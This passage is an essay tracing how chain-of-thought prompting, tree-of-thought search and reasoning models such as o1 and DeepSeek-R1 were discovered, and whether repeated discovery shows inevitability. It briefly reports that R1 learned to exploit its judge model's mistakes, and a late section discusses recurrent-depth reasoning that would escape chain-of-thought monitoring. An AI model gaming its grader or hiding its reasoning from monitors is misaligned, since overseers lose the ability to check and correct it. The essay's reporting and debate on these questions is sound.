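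They then trained a second model, called a verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. The largest GPT-3 generated 100 solutions to each problem, and the verifier selected the one it rated highest. This system solved about 55% of the problems, compared with 60% for a small sample of children aged 9 to 12.

So both groups knew that a model could benefit from writing out its steps, but they trained their models on thousands of human solutions. The game players found that GPT-3 could write out its steps without extra training.

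### The players of AI Dungeon

AI Dungeon is a text adventure made by the company Latitude. The player types any action, and a language model continues the story. In July 2020, paying players could use Dragon, a version of GPT-3 that Latitude had adapted to adventure stories. OpenAI had opened its own service only on 11 June, and just to selected outsiders, so for many people the game was the easiest way to try GPT-3.

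According to *NN Inner Monologue*, players and early users of OpenAI's service noticed that the model failed at simple arithmetic if they only asked for the answer. They could get it to succeed by having a fictional character work through the problem in conversation. One popular choice was Holo, a wolf goddess from a Japanese series of novels.

Branwen's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* lists the early evidence, including three anonymous items from the message board 4chan and two Twitter posts by a user called kleptid. One of the 4chan items is a screenshot in which a different fictional character does arithmetic. The Twitter posts, both from 17 July 2020, are the earliest items on the list with an exact date. They show that the technique was discovered no more than about five weeks after OpenAI began giving outsiders access.

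Alex Reisner retold the story in *The Atlantic* in 2026, under the headline "How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI Reasoning". Lara Translate's *The Strange Origin of AI's 'Reasoning' Abilities*, a summary of Reisner's article, gives the same month, game and forum as Branwen. The agreement is reassuring, but many later accounts may go back to Branwen, an early enthusiast who publicised the trick at the time. The headline is also overstated. Ling and colleagues had trained a model to write out its reasoning three years before the gamers' discovery, and the reasoning models of 2024 needed reinforcement learning as well as a prompt.

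Other users soon wrote about similar tricks. Zach Robertson's *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly* (2020) described getting GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers. Robertson first asked it how to break the task into parts, then ran separate sessions of the game, one to take the next number off the list and another to keep a running total. GPT-3 could do simple sums this way but had trouble with large ones. Robertson called the idea unoriginal but knew of no earlier implementation. According to Lara Translate, Robertson later remembered little about the discovery.

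The method was also unreliable. One reader pasted Robertson's opening question into the game and got a suggestion to use a function called "recursive_sum()". Robertson replied that the reader had probably given up too soon, because the player has to correct the model and give it more information. Another commenter worried that in these demonstrations the human does a lot of the work in writing the prompt. Someone else offered the game's characters $1,000 to learn to balance parentheses and got a story that mostly described a character writing the right answer on a blackboard, without showing the answer.

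These problems affect what the players can get credit for. You can't tell from a few impressive transcripts how many failures a player threw away, or how much the player's hints contributed. To find out, someone had to fix a prompt in advance and run it on a large set of questions.

At least one user seems to have tried this in 2020. Branwen's directory lists a piece by a user named Brockman with "69% Dev" in its title, which refers to the practice questions of Word in Context, a test of whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. OpenAI had reported that GPT-3 did no better than chance on this test. Judging by the title, Brockman seems to have had the model clarify the words through a dialogue, but rewording a prompt can also raise a score for other reasons.

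By then the general idea was familiar to enthusiasts. In an answer to *How well can the GPT architecture solve the parity task*, a user reported that GPT-3 couldn't tell whether a string of digits contained an odd or even number of ones, and gave the two answers roughly equal odds. The user added that people were increasingly solving such problems by rewriting them as procedures with several steps, and suggested trying that on this one. Latitude also used a version of the method. Its 2021 post *How We Accidentally Gave our Bots Their Personalities* describes bots that wrote an intermediate step before scoring a piece of text.

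### From a trick to a measured method

Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell brought the trick into a research paper in February 2021. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* recommends getting GPT-3 to spread its reasoning over several steps, for instance by starting its answer with "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." This improved on the game, because anyone could add the same sentence to any question without inventing a character. Reynolds and McDonell illustrated the method with examples but didn't report a score for it. Their benchmark results were for translation from French.

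Maxwell Nye and colleagues, mostly at Google, published *Show Your Work* on 30 November 2021. They had models write intermediate results in what they called a scratchpad. In one experiment, the model had to evaluate polynomials, such as 3*x*² − 2*x* at *x* = 4. It got 8.8% right with a few examples in the prompt, and 20.1% when those examples included the working. Fine-tuning raised these figures to 31.8% without the scratchpad and 50.7% with it.

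"Show Your Work" (Nye et al., 2021) trained models with no more than a billion parameters to add long numbers on a scratchpad. So a small model can learn to use written steps for one narrow task when trained to. The size threshold that people discuss applies to prompting, where the model has to work out what to do from a few examples or an instruction.

Wei and colleagues followed on 28 January 2022. They put eight worked examples in the prompt and did not retrain the model. One question described a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only final answers, but with worked examples it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct.

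The polynomials had been a narrow test, but Wei and colleagues showed that a single method worked on arithmetic, common-sense questions and symbolic puzzles. The gains appeared only in large models, and written steps made the smallest ones worse. A later version of the paper added Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters. Chain-of-thought prompting raised its score on GSM8K from 17.9% to 56.9%, slightly above the score OpenAI had achieved with a trained verifier.

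In May 2022, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues at the University of Tokyo and Google removed the examples as well. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, they started the model's answer with "Let's think step by step." The score of a recent version of GPT-3 rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of 600 arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K.

"Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners" also tested other wordings on MultiArith. The sentence Reynolds and McDonell had published in February 2021, without measuring its effect, scored 72.2%, nearly as high as "Let's think step by step". "Don't think. Just feel." scored 18.8%, about the same as no instruction.

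| Work | Released | What the model needed | Score without written steps | Score with written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | May 2017 | Training on about 100,000 solutions | Not tested | 36.4% on algebra questions |
| AI Dungeon players | July 2020 | A conversation with a character | None | None |
| Reynolds and McDonell | February 2021 | One sentence | None at the time | None at the time |
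| Cobbe and colleagues | October 2021 | Training on about 7,500 solutions | 5.2% on GSM8K | 20.6% on GSM8K |
| Nye and colleagues | November 2021 | A few worked examples | 8.8% on polynomials | 20.1% on polynomials |
| Wei and colleagues (PaLM) | January 2022, PaLM added later | Eight worked examples | 17.9% on GSM8K | 56.9% on GSM8K |
| Kojima and colleagues | May 2022 | One sentence | 17.7% on MultiArith | 78.7% on MultiArith |

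The seven rows are not all independent discoveries. Maarten Bosma co-wrote both the scratchpad paper and the paper by Wei and colleagues, and the two groups worked at the same company. Kojima and colleagues built directly on the work of Wei and colleagues. The players were reading the same forums, and all of them started looking because a new model was surprisingly good at writing but bad at arithmetic.

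Branwen says that EleutherAI (a group of volunteer researchers) and then several academic groups "rediscovered" the method. That may be right, but a group that published separately may still have known of the earlier discoveries. A Google researcher could easily have heard of a trick that enthusiasts had discussed widely, even if no citation shows it.

### Noticed, measured and widely used

Anyone who asks when chain-of-thought prompting arrived could mean one of three dates.

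- **First noticed:** July 2020, when players and early users got GPT-3 to solve problems in steps.
- **First measured:** November 2021, when Nye and colleagues compared prompts with and without the working, or January 2022 for a broad set of tasks. Brockman's score would move this back to 2020 if the gain really came from written steps.
- **Widely used:** the spring of 2022 among researchers. Training models on such reasoning took longer to become routine.

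The last date is the least exact, because use spread gradually. Google featured the method when it announced PaLM in April 2022. In October it published Flan-PaLM, a version fine-tuned partly on examples of written reasoning. Branwen writes that by 2023, training on model-generated chain-of-thought text was standard.

The apparent speed of discovery depends on which of these dates is used. The field looks extremely quick by the first, since people found the trick within weeks of getting a model that could do it. If the second is used, nobody properly tested the method for well over a year, even though trying it takes one sentence. Most histories of machine learning use only the dates of papers, which would put the discovery in late 2021 or early 2022 and show a cluster at Google.

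The three events also need different people. Noticing took curiosity and access to GPT-3, and people playing with the model had an advantage because they kept talking to it after it had failed. Measuring took patience, a fixed set of questions and some reason to think the result was worth publishing. Adoption depended on organisations with large models believing the result, and Google's scores gave them much better grounds for believing it than a screenshot from 4chan did.

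Researchers could have measured the effect sooner with existing tests. GSM8K came out only in October 2021, but MultiArith had been available since 2015 and the algebra questions since 2017. Someone with access to GPT-3 could have run the comparison in August 2020. Mendel's results on heredity are a partial parallel, though they were neglected for 35 years and the wait here was 18 months.

### Did the 18 months matter?

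In February 2023, the AI company Conjecture warned in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* that drawing out the hidden abilities of existing models speeds up AI just as discovering new abilities does. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, which it said had taken a few years to spread beyond a small circle around AI Dungeon. It wrote that this delay had "drastically slowed down progress", and that labs began to fine-tune their models to use the method once it was public.

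About 18 months passed between the July 2020 posts and the paper by Wei and colleagues, which is less than "a few years", and Reynolds and McDonell had published the basic idea after seven months. But the larger claim doesn't depend on the exact length of the gap. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, asked Conjecture why it believed the delay had drastically slowed progress.

Paul Christiano doubted almost every part of the story. He thought that people in the labs had discussed the idea many times, and that anyone who wanted a model to do mathematics would try it. He didn't believe that the work on GSM8K, or on Google's mathematics model Minerva, took the idea from AI Dungeon. In his view, the method caught on around the time of PaLM because models had become good enough to use it productively. He estimated that any delay had almost no effect on AI timelines, and said that any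 effect must have come from slower growth in investment.

He also asked what important gain fine-tuning was supposed to have brought, since by his account it played no part in ChatGPT or the programming models Codex and AlphaCode.

Conjecture replied that several sources had told it the AI Dungeon story, and cited a Reddit comment by Branwen. It named PaLM as a leading example of a model that had benefited from fine-tuning. It said it didn't know what OpenAI had used for ChatGPT, and asked Christiano to share any information he had. It also argued that publication could speed things up in a second way, because written reasoning made models more impressive and more useful to customers. This attracted money and attention, and money that arrived earlier had longer to compound.

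PaLM's early results on GSM8K came from prompting, so it is a poor example of fine-tuning. The clearest case of Google training PaLM on written reasoning is Flan-PaLM, which came six months later. Still, Conjecture was right that publication led to such training fairly quickly.

Christiano's claim about the labs deserves some weight because he worked at OpenAI until early 2021. By October 2021, Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI had measured a fourfold gain from training on full solutions, which partly supports him. But he gave no dates or documents, and researchers could know that training on solutions helps without knowing that a prompt is enough. If the second point was common knowledge at OpenAI, it's a little surprising that Cobbe and colleagues didn't include a prompted model for comparison.

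#### Were the models ready in 2020?

According to Branwen, the method starts to work above about 80 billion parameters, while Wei and colleagues put the threshold at around 100 billion. The threshold isn't sharp, since a version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters improved from 9.6% to 29.9% on GSM8K with the method. But in July 2020, GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, was the only publicly known model of the ordinary kind that was anywhere near large enough.

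This limits how much harm the slow spread could have done at first. If someone had published a convincing paper in August 2020, OpenAI and its customers could have used the result, but nearly everyone else would have needed to build a much larger model first. Google announced LaMDA in May 2021, so the delay that mattered for Google may have been closer to eight months than 18.

Limited access to GPT-3 slowed measurement but explains less of the delay. OpenAI kept a waiting list until November 2021, which must have put off many academics, but by March of that year it said that tens of thousands of developers were building on the model. Anyone willing to pay could also try Dragon through the game, although Latitude's changes made it poorly suited to careful tests.

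Kojima and colleagues also tested the original GPT-3, which was available in 2020, and their results count more directly against Christiano's explanation. "Let's think step by step" raised the model's score on MultiArith from about 3% to about 20%, and worked examples raised it from about 8% to about 44%. The model could therefore already benefit a great deal from written steps, and a researcher who tried them in 2020 would have seen a striking result.

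But Christiano spoke of using the method *productively*, and he has a better case on that point. A program that gets fewer than half of a set of easy sums right isn't very useful. Even with written steps, LaMDA reached only 14.3% on GSM8K, far below OpenAI's trained system. Competitive scores came with PaLM and with versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, neither of which was available in 2020.

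#### How large was the effect?

While people were neglecting the prompt, companies kept buying chips, training larger models and collecting better data. When Wei and colleagues published their results, other groups caught up quickly because they could try the method without building anything. By the end of May 2022, researchers had improved it by having the model answer several times and choosing the most common answer. They had also trained a model on its own successful reasoning and reduced the prompt to one sentence.

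Later in the exchange, Christiano said that failing to think of chain-of-thought is a particularly bad reason for progress to be slow now, because the idea is fairly obvious and has no long lead time, so people will catch up quickly. Conjecture, by contrast, worried that researchers too readily assume that what is obvious to them is obvious to everyone. The history gives that worry some support, since nobody made an easy and valuable comparison for more than a year, even though thousands of people could have.

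The two sides agree that an early paper might have increased investment by persuading some companies to build large models sooner, but they disagree about how much. GPT-3 had already given companies a strong reason to build them, and the big rush of money came after ChatGPT in November 2022, ten months after the paper by Wei and colleagues. It seems unlikely that better scores on word problems in 2020 would have had an effect on that scale.

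The evidence fits a modest delay much better than a drastic one. The record also doesn't support an estimate as confident as "almost zero", because 18 extra months of research on written reasoning might have led to reasoning models sooner, at least to the extent that a lack of ideas, rather than a lack of stronger models to train, was delaying them.

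## Reasoning models and search over reasoning steps

On 15 May 2023, Jieyi Long of the blockchain company Theta Labs posted a paper on "Tree-of-Thought". Two days later, Shunyu Yao and colleagues at Princeton and Google DeepMind posted one on "Tree of Thoughts". Both papers describe how to make a language model explore several lines of reasoning and backtrack from bad ones. Long and Yao's group almost certainly worked independently.

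In 2024 and 2025, at least four companies released reasoning models within about four months of OpenAI's o1. Those companies already knew from OpenAI that the approach worked, so the releases are weaker evidence of independent discovery than they appear to be.

### Two papers with almost the same name

A chain of thought is a single line of reasoning, so an early mistake usually ruins the rest. Yao and colleagues measured this with the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. GPT-4 solved only 4% of the games with chain-of-thought prompting, and about 60% of its attempts had already failed after the first step.

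A tree search keeps several partial solutions alive. Suppose the numbers are 2, 5, 7 and 8.

1. The model proposes some first steps, such as 7 × 8 = 56 (leaving 2, 5 and 56) or 2 × 5 = 10 (leaving 7, 8 and 10).
2. The model rates each position as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". It does this three times per position to reduce the effect of a bad guess.
3. A program keeps the five best positions and drops the rest. With luck, 56 goes at this point because it is too big.
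4. The model extends the positions that are left. From 7, 8 and 10 it can find 10 − 7 = 3, and then 3 × 8 = 24.

This raised GPT-4's success rate to 74%, or 45% if the program kept only one position at a time. The extra computation explains only part of the gain. When GPT-4 wrote 100 separate chains of thought and a problem counted as solved if any of them was right, its success rate was only 49%.

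To solve small crosswords, Yao and colleagues used a search that follows one path until it looks hopeless and then returns to an earlier point. With this search, the model got 60% of the words right, compared with under 16% for chain-of-thought prompting and 20% for a version of the search that couldn't go back.

*Large Language Model Guided Tree-of-Thought* (Long, 2023) applies the same idea to small Sudoku puzzles. The model fills in a few cells, and a program checks whether the board breaks the rules. If it does, or if more than five continuations from the same board have failed, a controller goes back a step. GPT-3.5 solved all ten 3×3 puzzles this way, nine of the ten 4×4 and eight of the ten 5×5. It solved about half of the larger puzzles when given worked examples in the prompt but no search. Thirty puzzles is a small test, but the method is clear enough to compare with other versions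 of the idea.

The methods differ mainly in how they judge a partial solution. Long used a program that checked it against the rules of Sudoku, while Yao and colleagues used the model itself. A program doesn't make mistakes about the rules, but many problems have no such rules. Using a model works for almost any problem, though GPT-4 sometimes rejected a correct crossword because it didn't recognise an obsolete word like "agend".

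Long later compared the papers in *Update tot.en.mdx*, an edit to the Prompt Engineering Guide's *Tree of Thoughts* page. He called their main ideas similar and said the main difference was that Yao and colleagues used standard search procedures, while his controller used reinforcement learning to learn when to backtrack. His paper proposes such a controller, but the one he tested followed two fixed rules, so the systems the two teams built were more alike than his comparison suggests.

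Neither paper cites the other. The best evidence that they were independent is a footnote in which Yao and colleagues date their experiments to 5–16 May, which means they had been running them for ten days when Long's paper appeared. Yao's paper came out two days after Long's, so Long can't have read it, although he knew and cites Yao's earlier work on ReAct.

A common source for the idea is harder to rule out. On 1 May, Yuxi Xie and colleagues had posted a method in which a model scores its own reasoning steps and keeps the best few. Yao and colleagues, who began their experiments four days later, describe it as very relevant to their own method. Long doesn't cite it. On 24 May another group posted a tree search for language models, making four related methods in just over three weeks.

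All four groups could draw on the same earlier work. Computer scientists have used tree search since the 1950s, and both Tree of Thoughts papers mention game-playing programs in the AlphaGo family, which combine tree search with neural networks. Anyone could pay to use a good language model, and the method required no training. One of the discoverers worked alone at a blockchain company, which is good evidence that thousands of other people could have found the method too.

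### How reasoning models are trained

Tree of Thoughts needs a program outside the model to manage the search. A reasoning model manages much of the search in its own text. It tries an approach, checks the result, writes something like "wait", and tries another. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) explains that a long chain of thought can in principle reproduce a tree search by moving forward and then revisiting earlier points. But models don't do this reliably without training for it.

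*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives one of the fullest public accounts of that training. Its simplest version, R1-Zero, began with an ordinary pretrained model and repeated these steps:

1. Take a question whose answer a program can check, such as a competition problem with a numerical answer.
2. Have the model write 16 solutions.
3. Give each solution a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For programming problems, run the code on test cases. (A separate reward encourages the model to put its reasoning and its answer in the right places.)
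4. Compare each solution with the other 15.
5. Adjust the model's parameters so that it becomes more likely to write the better solutions and less likely to write the worse ones, with a limit on how far one update can move it.

The comparison in step 4 uses a method from DeepSeek, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). If solution *i* gets reward *r*ᵢ, its "advantage" is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

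If 4 of the 16 solutions are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right solution gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, its advantage is +3.87, so training reinforces rare successes more strongly. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The starting model therefore has to be good enough to succeed occasionally.

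This procedure doesn't grade the intermediate steps or show the model how to reason. R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million solutions over 10,400 updates. Its score on AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When DeepSeek took the most common of 16 answers to each problem, the score was 86.7%. The solutions also grew much longer, and at one point in training the model suddenly began to write "wait" far more often.

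R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the finished model, R1, DeepSeek added thousands of examples with more readable reasoning, further fine-tuning, and rewards for helpfulness and for keeping to one language. These changes made R1 much better at following instructions but hardly affected the AIME score, which was 79.8% for R1.

The method works best where a program can check the answer. For tasks like writing, DeepSeek had to use another model as the judge, and it found that long training against such a judge taught R1 to exploit the judge's mistakes.

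### What researchers had published before o1

Most parts of this procedure were public before OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024. Branwen's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* lists many of the papers.

In March 2022, Eric Zelikman and colleagues published STaR, the "self-taught reasoner". As Long describes it, the model writes chains of reasoning, the researchers discard those that lead to wrong answers, and they fine-tune the model on the rest. STaR already rewards whatever reasoning produces a right answer, but it learns only from successes, while GRPO also makes failures less likely.

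Other researchers thought the model needed feedback on each step, because a solution can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. In November 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared feedback on steps with feedback on final answers. In May 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI published *Let's Verify Step by Step*, for which people had labelled about 800,000 steps as right or wrong. Lightman's team trained one model on these labels and another on final answers only, then used each to pick the best of many solutions to competition problems. The model trained on steps picked a right solution 78% of the time, compared with 72% for the model trained on final answers. In December 2023, a group that included several DeepSeek researchers published Math-Shepherd, which replaced the human labels with automatic ones.

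Zhihong Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek introduced GRPO in their DeepSeekMath paper of February 2024, seven months before o1. The usual method needed a second model, often as large as the first, to predict each solution's score. GRPO replaced those predictions with the average score of a group of solutions to the same problem, which saved a lot of memory. It gave a small model a modest but useful gain on competition math problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%.

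Three papers on spending more computation at answer time then came out within a week. On 31 July 2024, Bradley Brown and colleagues reported that a model fixed 15.9% of a set of real software bugs with one attempt each, and 56% when it had 250 attempts at each bug and any success counted. On 1 August, Yangzhen Wu and colleagues posted a study of how best to divide computation between model size and search. On 6 August, Charlie Snell and colleagues presented evidence that a small model given extra time could beat one 14 times larger on some problems. The papers came out too close together for any group to have built its project on another's, so this is a reasonable example of multiple discovery, at least for the broad finding that extra computation at answer time can stand in for a larger model.

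By the time OpenAI announced o1, researchers elsewhere had already trained models on correct reasoning that the models had generated themselves. STaR had described this method 30 months earlier. Several groups also knew that giving a model more time to answer improved its results. None of them had published R1-Zero's later finding that training with simple rewards at a large scale makes a model reason at great length and correct itself.

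### What OpenAI announced and what it kept back

OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. Its announcement, *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, told competitors a good deal:

- OpenAI had trained the model by large-scale reinforcement learning to use its chain of thought well.
- The score kept rising with more reinforcement learning, and also with more time to think about each question. Two graphs showed this on AIME.
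- The gain was enormous. GPT-4o solved 12% of the AIME problems on average, while o1 solved 74%.
- The model had learned to notice its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones, and change its approach. A few complete examples showed what this looked like.

OpenAI didn't publish the algorithm behind o1, the training questions or the way it scored solutions, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users. Outsiders didn't know whether o1 used tree search or feedback on individual steps, but many guessed that it did.

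The first hints came in November 2023, when Reuters reported that an OpenAI project known as Q* could solve school-level mathematics problems. In July 2024, Reuters described a successor, Strawberry, and a source compared its method with STaR. A careful reader could have begun similar work then, two months before the September announcement. September is therefore the latest sensible starting point for measuring how long competitors took to catch up.

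### The models that followed

| Released | Model | Time after o1 | What the company published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview | 10 weeks | Scores, and the model's visible reasoning |
| 28 November 2024 | Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview | 11 weeks | The model itself, but no training method |
| 19 December 2024 | Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 14 weeks | The model's visible reasoning |
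| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 19 weeks | The model and a detailed report |
| 20 January 2025 | Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5 | 19 weeks | A detailed report |

Alibaba released the finished QwQ-32B in March 2025, in a post that *Beyond Model Scaling* (2026) lists as "Embracing the power of reinforcement learning".

DeepSeek and Moonshot both released their reports on 20 January, so neither could have trained its model in response to the other's report. Both had the model write several solutions to each question and compared each solution with the group's average. Neither used tree search or graded individual steps. Unlike DeepSeek's model, Kimi k1.5 handled images and was trained to avoid unnecessarily long solutions. The shared date itself means little, since Chinese New Year was nine days away and both companies probably wanted to release before the holiday.

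But both companies already knew about OpenAI's o1 models. The first version of *DeepSeek-R1* credited those models with being the first to improve reasoning by lengthening the chain of thought, and compared R1 with o1 throughout. It also reported that DeepSeek had tried step-by-step grading and tree search without much success. DeepSeek evidently knew what it wanted to achieve but had to find out how. The introduction to the revised version doesn't mention o1. Someone who read only that version might easily think that DeepSeek had started from chain-of-thought prompting without knowing about OpenAI's result.

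#### How far had the followers got already?

DeepSeek has the best documented claim to have been pursuing the same approach as OpenAI. GRPO predates o1, and several of the people behind GRPO and Math-Shepherd later became core contributors to R1. The list of contributions in *DeepSeek-R1* credits Junxiao Song with proposing GRPO and introducing rule-based rewards for mathematics, and Peiyi Wang and Daya Guo with showing that rewards for right answers produce long chains of thought. The list gives no dates, so we can't tell from it whether Wang and Guo discovered o1's central result independently, before o1 was announced in September 2024, or already knew that such a result existed.

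Mark Chen, a research leader at OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas OpenAI had used on the way to o1. OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate a competitor's originality, but Chen couldn't have known what happened inside DeepSeek, and by "independently" he may have meant only that DeepSeek had worked out for itself the details OpenAI hadn't published.

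Flood Sung, a researcher on Moonshot's Kimi k1.5, wrote on the Chinese website Zhihu that a colleague had shown the value of long chains of thought more than a year earlier, by training a small model to do long arithmetic. The company had put the idea aside, largely because of the cost, and concentrated on models that could read long texts. It returned to the idea after o1 came out. Sung also described looking for clues in public talks by OpenAI's researchers. If the account is accurate, Moonshot had the idea before o1 but lacked the confidence to spend heavily on it.

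On 19 September 2024, one week after the o1 announcement, Aviral Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind posted a paper on using reinforcement learning to teach a model to correct its own answers. They couldn't have designed and run those experiments in a week, so their work can't have depended on the announcement. It overlaps with o1 in purpose but covers only part of the mechanism, since their model made a first attempt and then a second, whereas o1 could change course many times within a single chain of thought.

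#### Did DeepSeek copy OpenAI's outputs?

A follower could also have learned from o1 more directly, by training on the output of OpenAI's models. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), media reports in January 2025 suggested that researchers at OpenAI believed DeepSeek had done this. During peer review of the R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 hadn't learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

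*DeepSeek-R1* admits a weaker form of influence. It says that R1's starting model learned from ordinary web pages, some of which contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The starting model may have picked up some of those models' abilities without anyone at DeepSeek intending it.

DeepSeek hasn't published its training data, so outsiders can't fully check its denial. But the denial is plausible, because OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning and other groups soon got similar behaviour from the published method. Within days of the R1 report, Jiayi Pan and colleagues at Berkeley released TinyZero, a small model trained in the same way that learned to search and check its own work in a number puzzle much like the Game of 24. They put the cost at under $30.

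### Why a discovery made after an announcement is weaker evidence

The companies that built reasoning models after o1 already knew that one existed, so their success tells us very little about when they would have built one without that knowledge. Galileo was in a similar position in 1609, when he heard that someone in the Netherlands had made a tube that brought distant objects closer and soon built one himself. Working out the lenses took skill, but he already knew that such a tube could be made.

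An announcement rules out most of the wrong directions. Suppose there are ten plausible ways to make models reason better, only one of them works, and each takes three months to test properly. A group that tries them in random order will need 5.5 tests on average, or about 16 months, while a group that knows which one works will need three months. If there were 100 plausible ways, the uninformed group would need more than 12 years on average, but the informed group would still need only three months. Seeing the informed group finish in three months therefore doesn't tell us whether there were ten plausible ways or 100.

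OpenAI said that o1 used reinforcement learning on chains of thought but didn't specify which version, and DeepSeek spent time on some that didn't work. Google, DeepSeek and several universities were already testing similar ideas before o1. That makes it hard to believe the method would have stayed undiscovered for a decade without OpenAI, though it doesn't show that someone else would have demonstrated it by early 2025.

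Announcements also make it easier to get money and computing time. A researcher who proposes an expensive experiment normally has to persuade managers that it might work. After 12 September 2024, the researcher could point to OpenAI's graphs. The Moonshot account suggests that this mattered at least as much as the idea itself. The reinforcement learning wasn't especially expensive for a company that already had a strong model. DeepSeek put the cost of turning its base model into R1 at about $294,000. The main obstacle may have been companies' priorities, which success elsewhere can change quickly.

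For the same reason, the number of companies that followed o1 adds little evidence that others were close to finding the method. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Google and Moonshot had all heard about o1, so their models are mostly repeated evidence that a well-equipped company could reproduce the result once it knew the result was possible. If they had found the method without that news, each would have been separate evidence that others were close. Tree of Thoughts had only two discoverers and much less commercial importance, but it is better evidence that a discovery was about to happen anyway.

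OpenAI kept o1's method secret, but a detailed public account of a comparable method appeared 19 weeks after the announcement. That is evidence on whether a company can announce a result and keep the method to itself. Because the 19 weeks are counted from the announcement, they don't show how long the field would have taken if OpenAI had never built o1, or had built it and said nothing.

Much of the later work can't count as independent either. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* quotes the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, who reviewed the *Nature* paper, as saying that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand". The AI researcher Huan Sun told Scientific American that R1 might have inspired, in some way, almost all the 2025 work on reinforcement learning in language models.

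### Recurrent depth and OpenAI's Astra

In September 2026, a similar question came up about reasoning that doesn't appear in text. According to a TechCrunch story quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) and based on a report in The Information, OpenAI's Astra model would make limited use of "recurrent depth". An ordinary language model passes each word fragment through a stack of layers once. A model with recurrent depth sends its internal numbers through some layers several times before it writes the next fragment, so it can do more computation on a hard problem without writing anything down.

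In 2018, researchers at Google published the Universal Transformer, a transformer that reused its layers. In December 2024, Shibo Hao and colleagues trained a model to reason partly in its internal numerical states instead of words. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning: A Recurrent Depth Approach*, published by Jonas Geiping and colleagues in February 2025, described a model with 3.5 billion parameters that also reused layers. Its scores on some tests rose when it looped through them more times before answering.

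That was 19 months before the news about Astra, so OpenAI had plenty of time to read the paper. OpenAI's researchers may also have had the idea independently, and Astra's version may work quite differently. Without a description of it, the safest reading is that OpenAI adopted an approach others had already published, in which case Astra isn't a second discovery.

Companies seem to have known about the idea but held back for other reasons. Safety researchers value a readable chain of thought because people and other programs can check it for signs that a model is planning something harmful. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted by Slashdot, called the technique "playing with fire" and described a taboo against it that OpenAI and Anthropic had worked to establish. Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, worried that companies would scale it up until models did nearly all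 their reasoning out of sight. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that keeping the chain of thought useful for monitoring was still a core goal of the company's research.

The top-rated comment on the Slashdot story is the familiar argument that if OpenAI doesn't pursue the technique as far as it will go, "someone else will". That is a prediction about companies' choices, and a list of earlier discoverers can't settle it. Everyone who might use recurrent depth could already read about it in 2025. The report about Astra added the news that a leading company thought it worth using, much as o1's announcement had done for reinforcement learning. If a competitor releases a model with recurrent depth in 2027, it will be very hard to tell whether the competitor would have done so without that news.

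## Whether repeated discovery shows that a technique was inevitable

People who call a technique inevitable can mean three different things.

- **Someone would have found it eventually.** Mendel's laws pass this test, although it took 35 years.
- **Someone would have found it at about the same time.** PAL and Program of Thoughts, which came out four days apart, are a good example.
- **It would have taken the same form.** The two groups behind the Gumbel-Softmax trick arrived at the same equation, whereas the discoverers of energy conservation had rather different laws.

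The claim that publishing a technique changes little depends mainly on when the technique would otherwise have appeared. Even if it was certain to arrive by 2060, publishing it in 2020 could make a very large difference. Its exact form matters less, because a different method that does the same job can be used instead.

Two independent discoveries a few months apart are good evidence that the technique would have appeared at about the same time without one of the discoverers. Two discoveries 50 years apart show only that someone would have found it eventually. If both versions take the same form, that shows that people with similar training, tools and reading reached the same answer, but not that people with a different background would have.

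A technique that would have been found without one of its discoverers was also not necessarily inevitable. Suppose Price's apple-pickers get a second try at the same tree. If all the apples are equally easy to reach, an apple that two people grabbed the first time has a 63% chance of being grabbed the second time, the same as any other apple. Now suppose half the apples hang low and an average of 1.9 people reach for each, while an average of 0.1 reach for each of the rest. Almost every apple that two people grabbed must have been a low one, so its chance is about 84%, against 47% for an apple chosen at random. Repeated discovery is therefore evidence that something was easy to find, but even in this second case, about one in six of the apples that two people grabbed would stay on the tree the second time.

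### The case for inevitability

In *What Technology Wants* (2010), the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that inventions arrive once the earlier inventions they need are in place. He borrows an estimate from the engineer Danny Hillis, who supposed that tens of thousands of people may think of the same invention at once, but that only about one in ten gets through each further stage, such as seeing how it could work or settling the practical details. On this view, many other people are partway to an invention when the first person completes it. Kelly accepts that details vary. The many people who built light bulbs before Edison used different filaments and different shapes of glass, but all of them made a wire glow inside a bulb.

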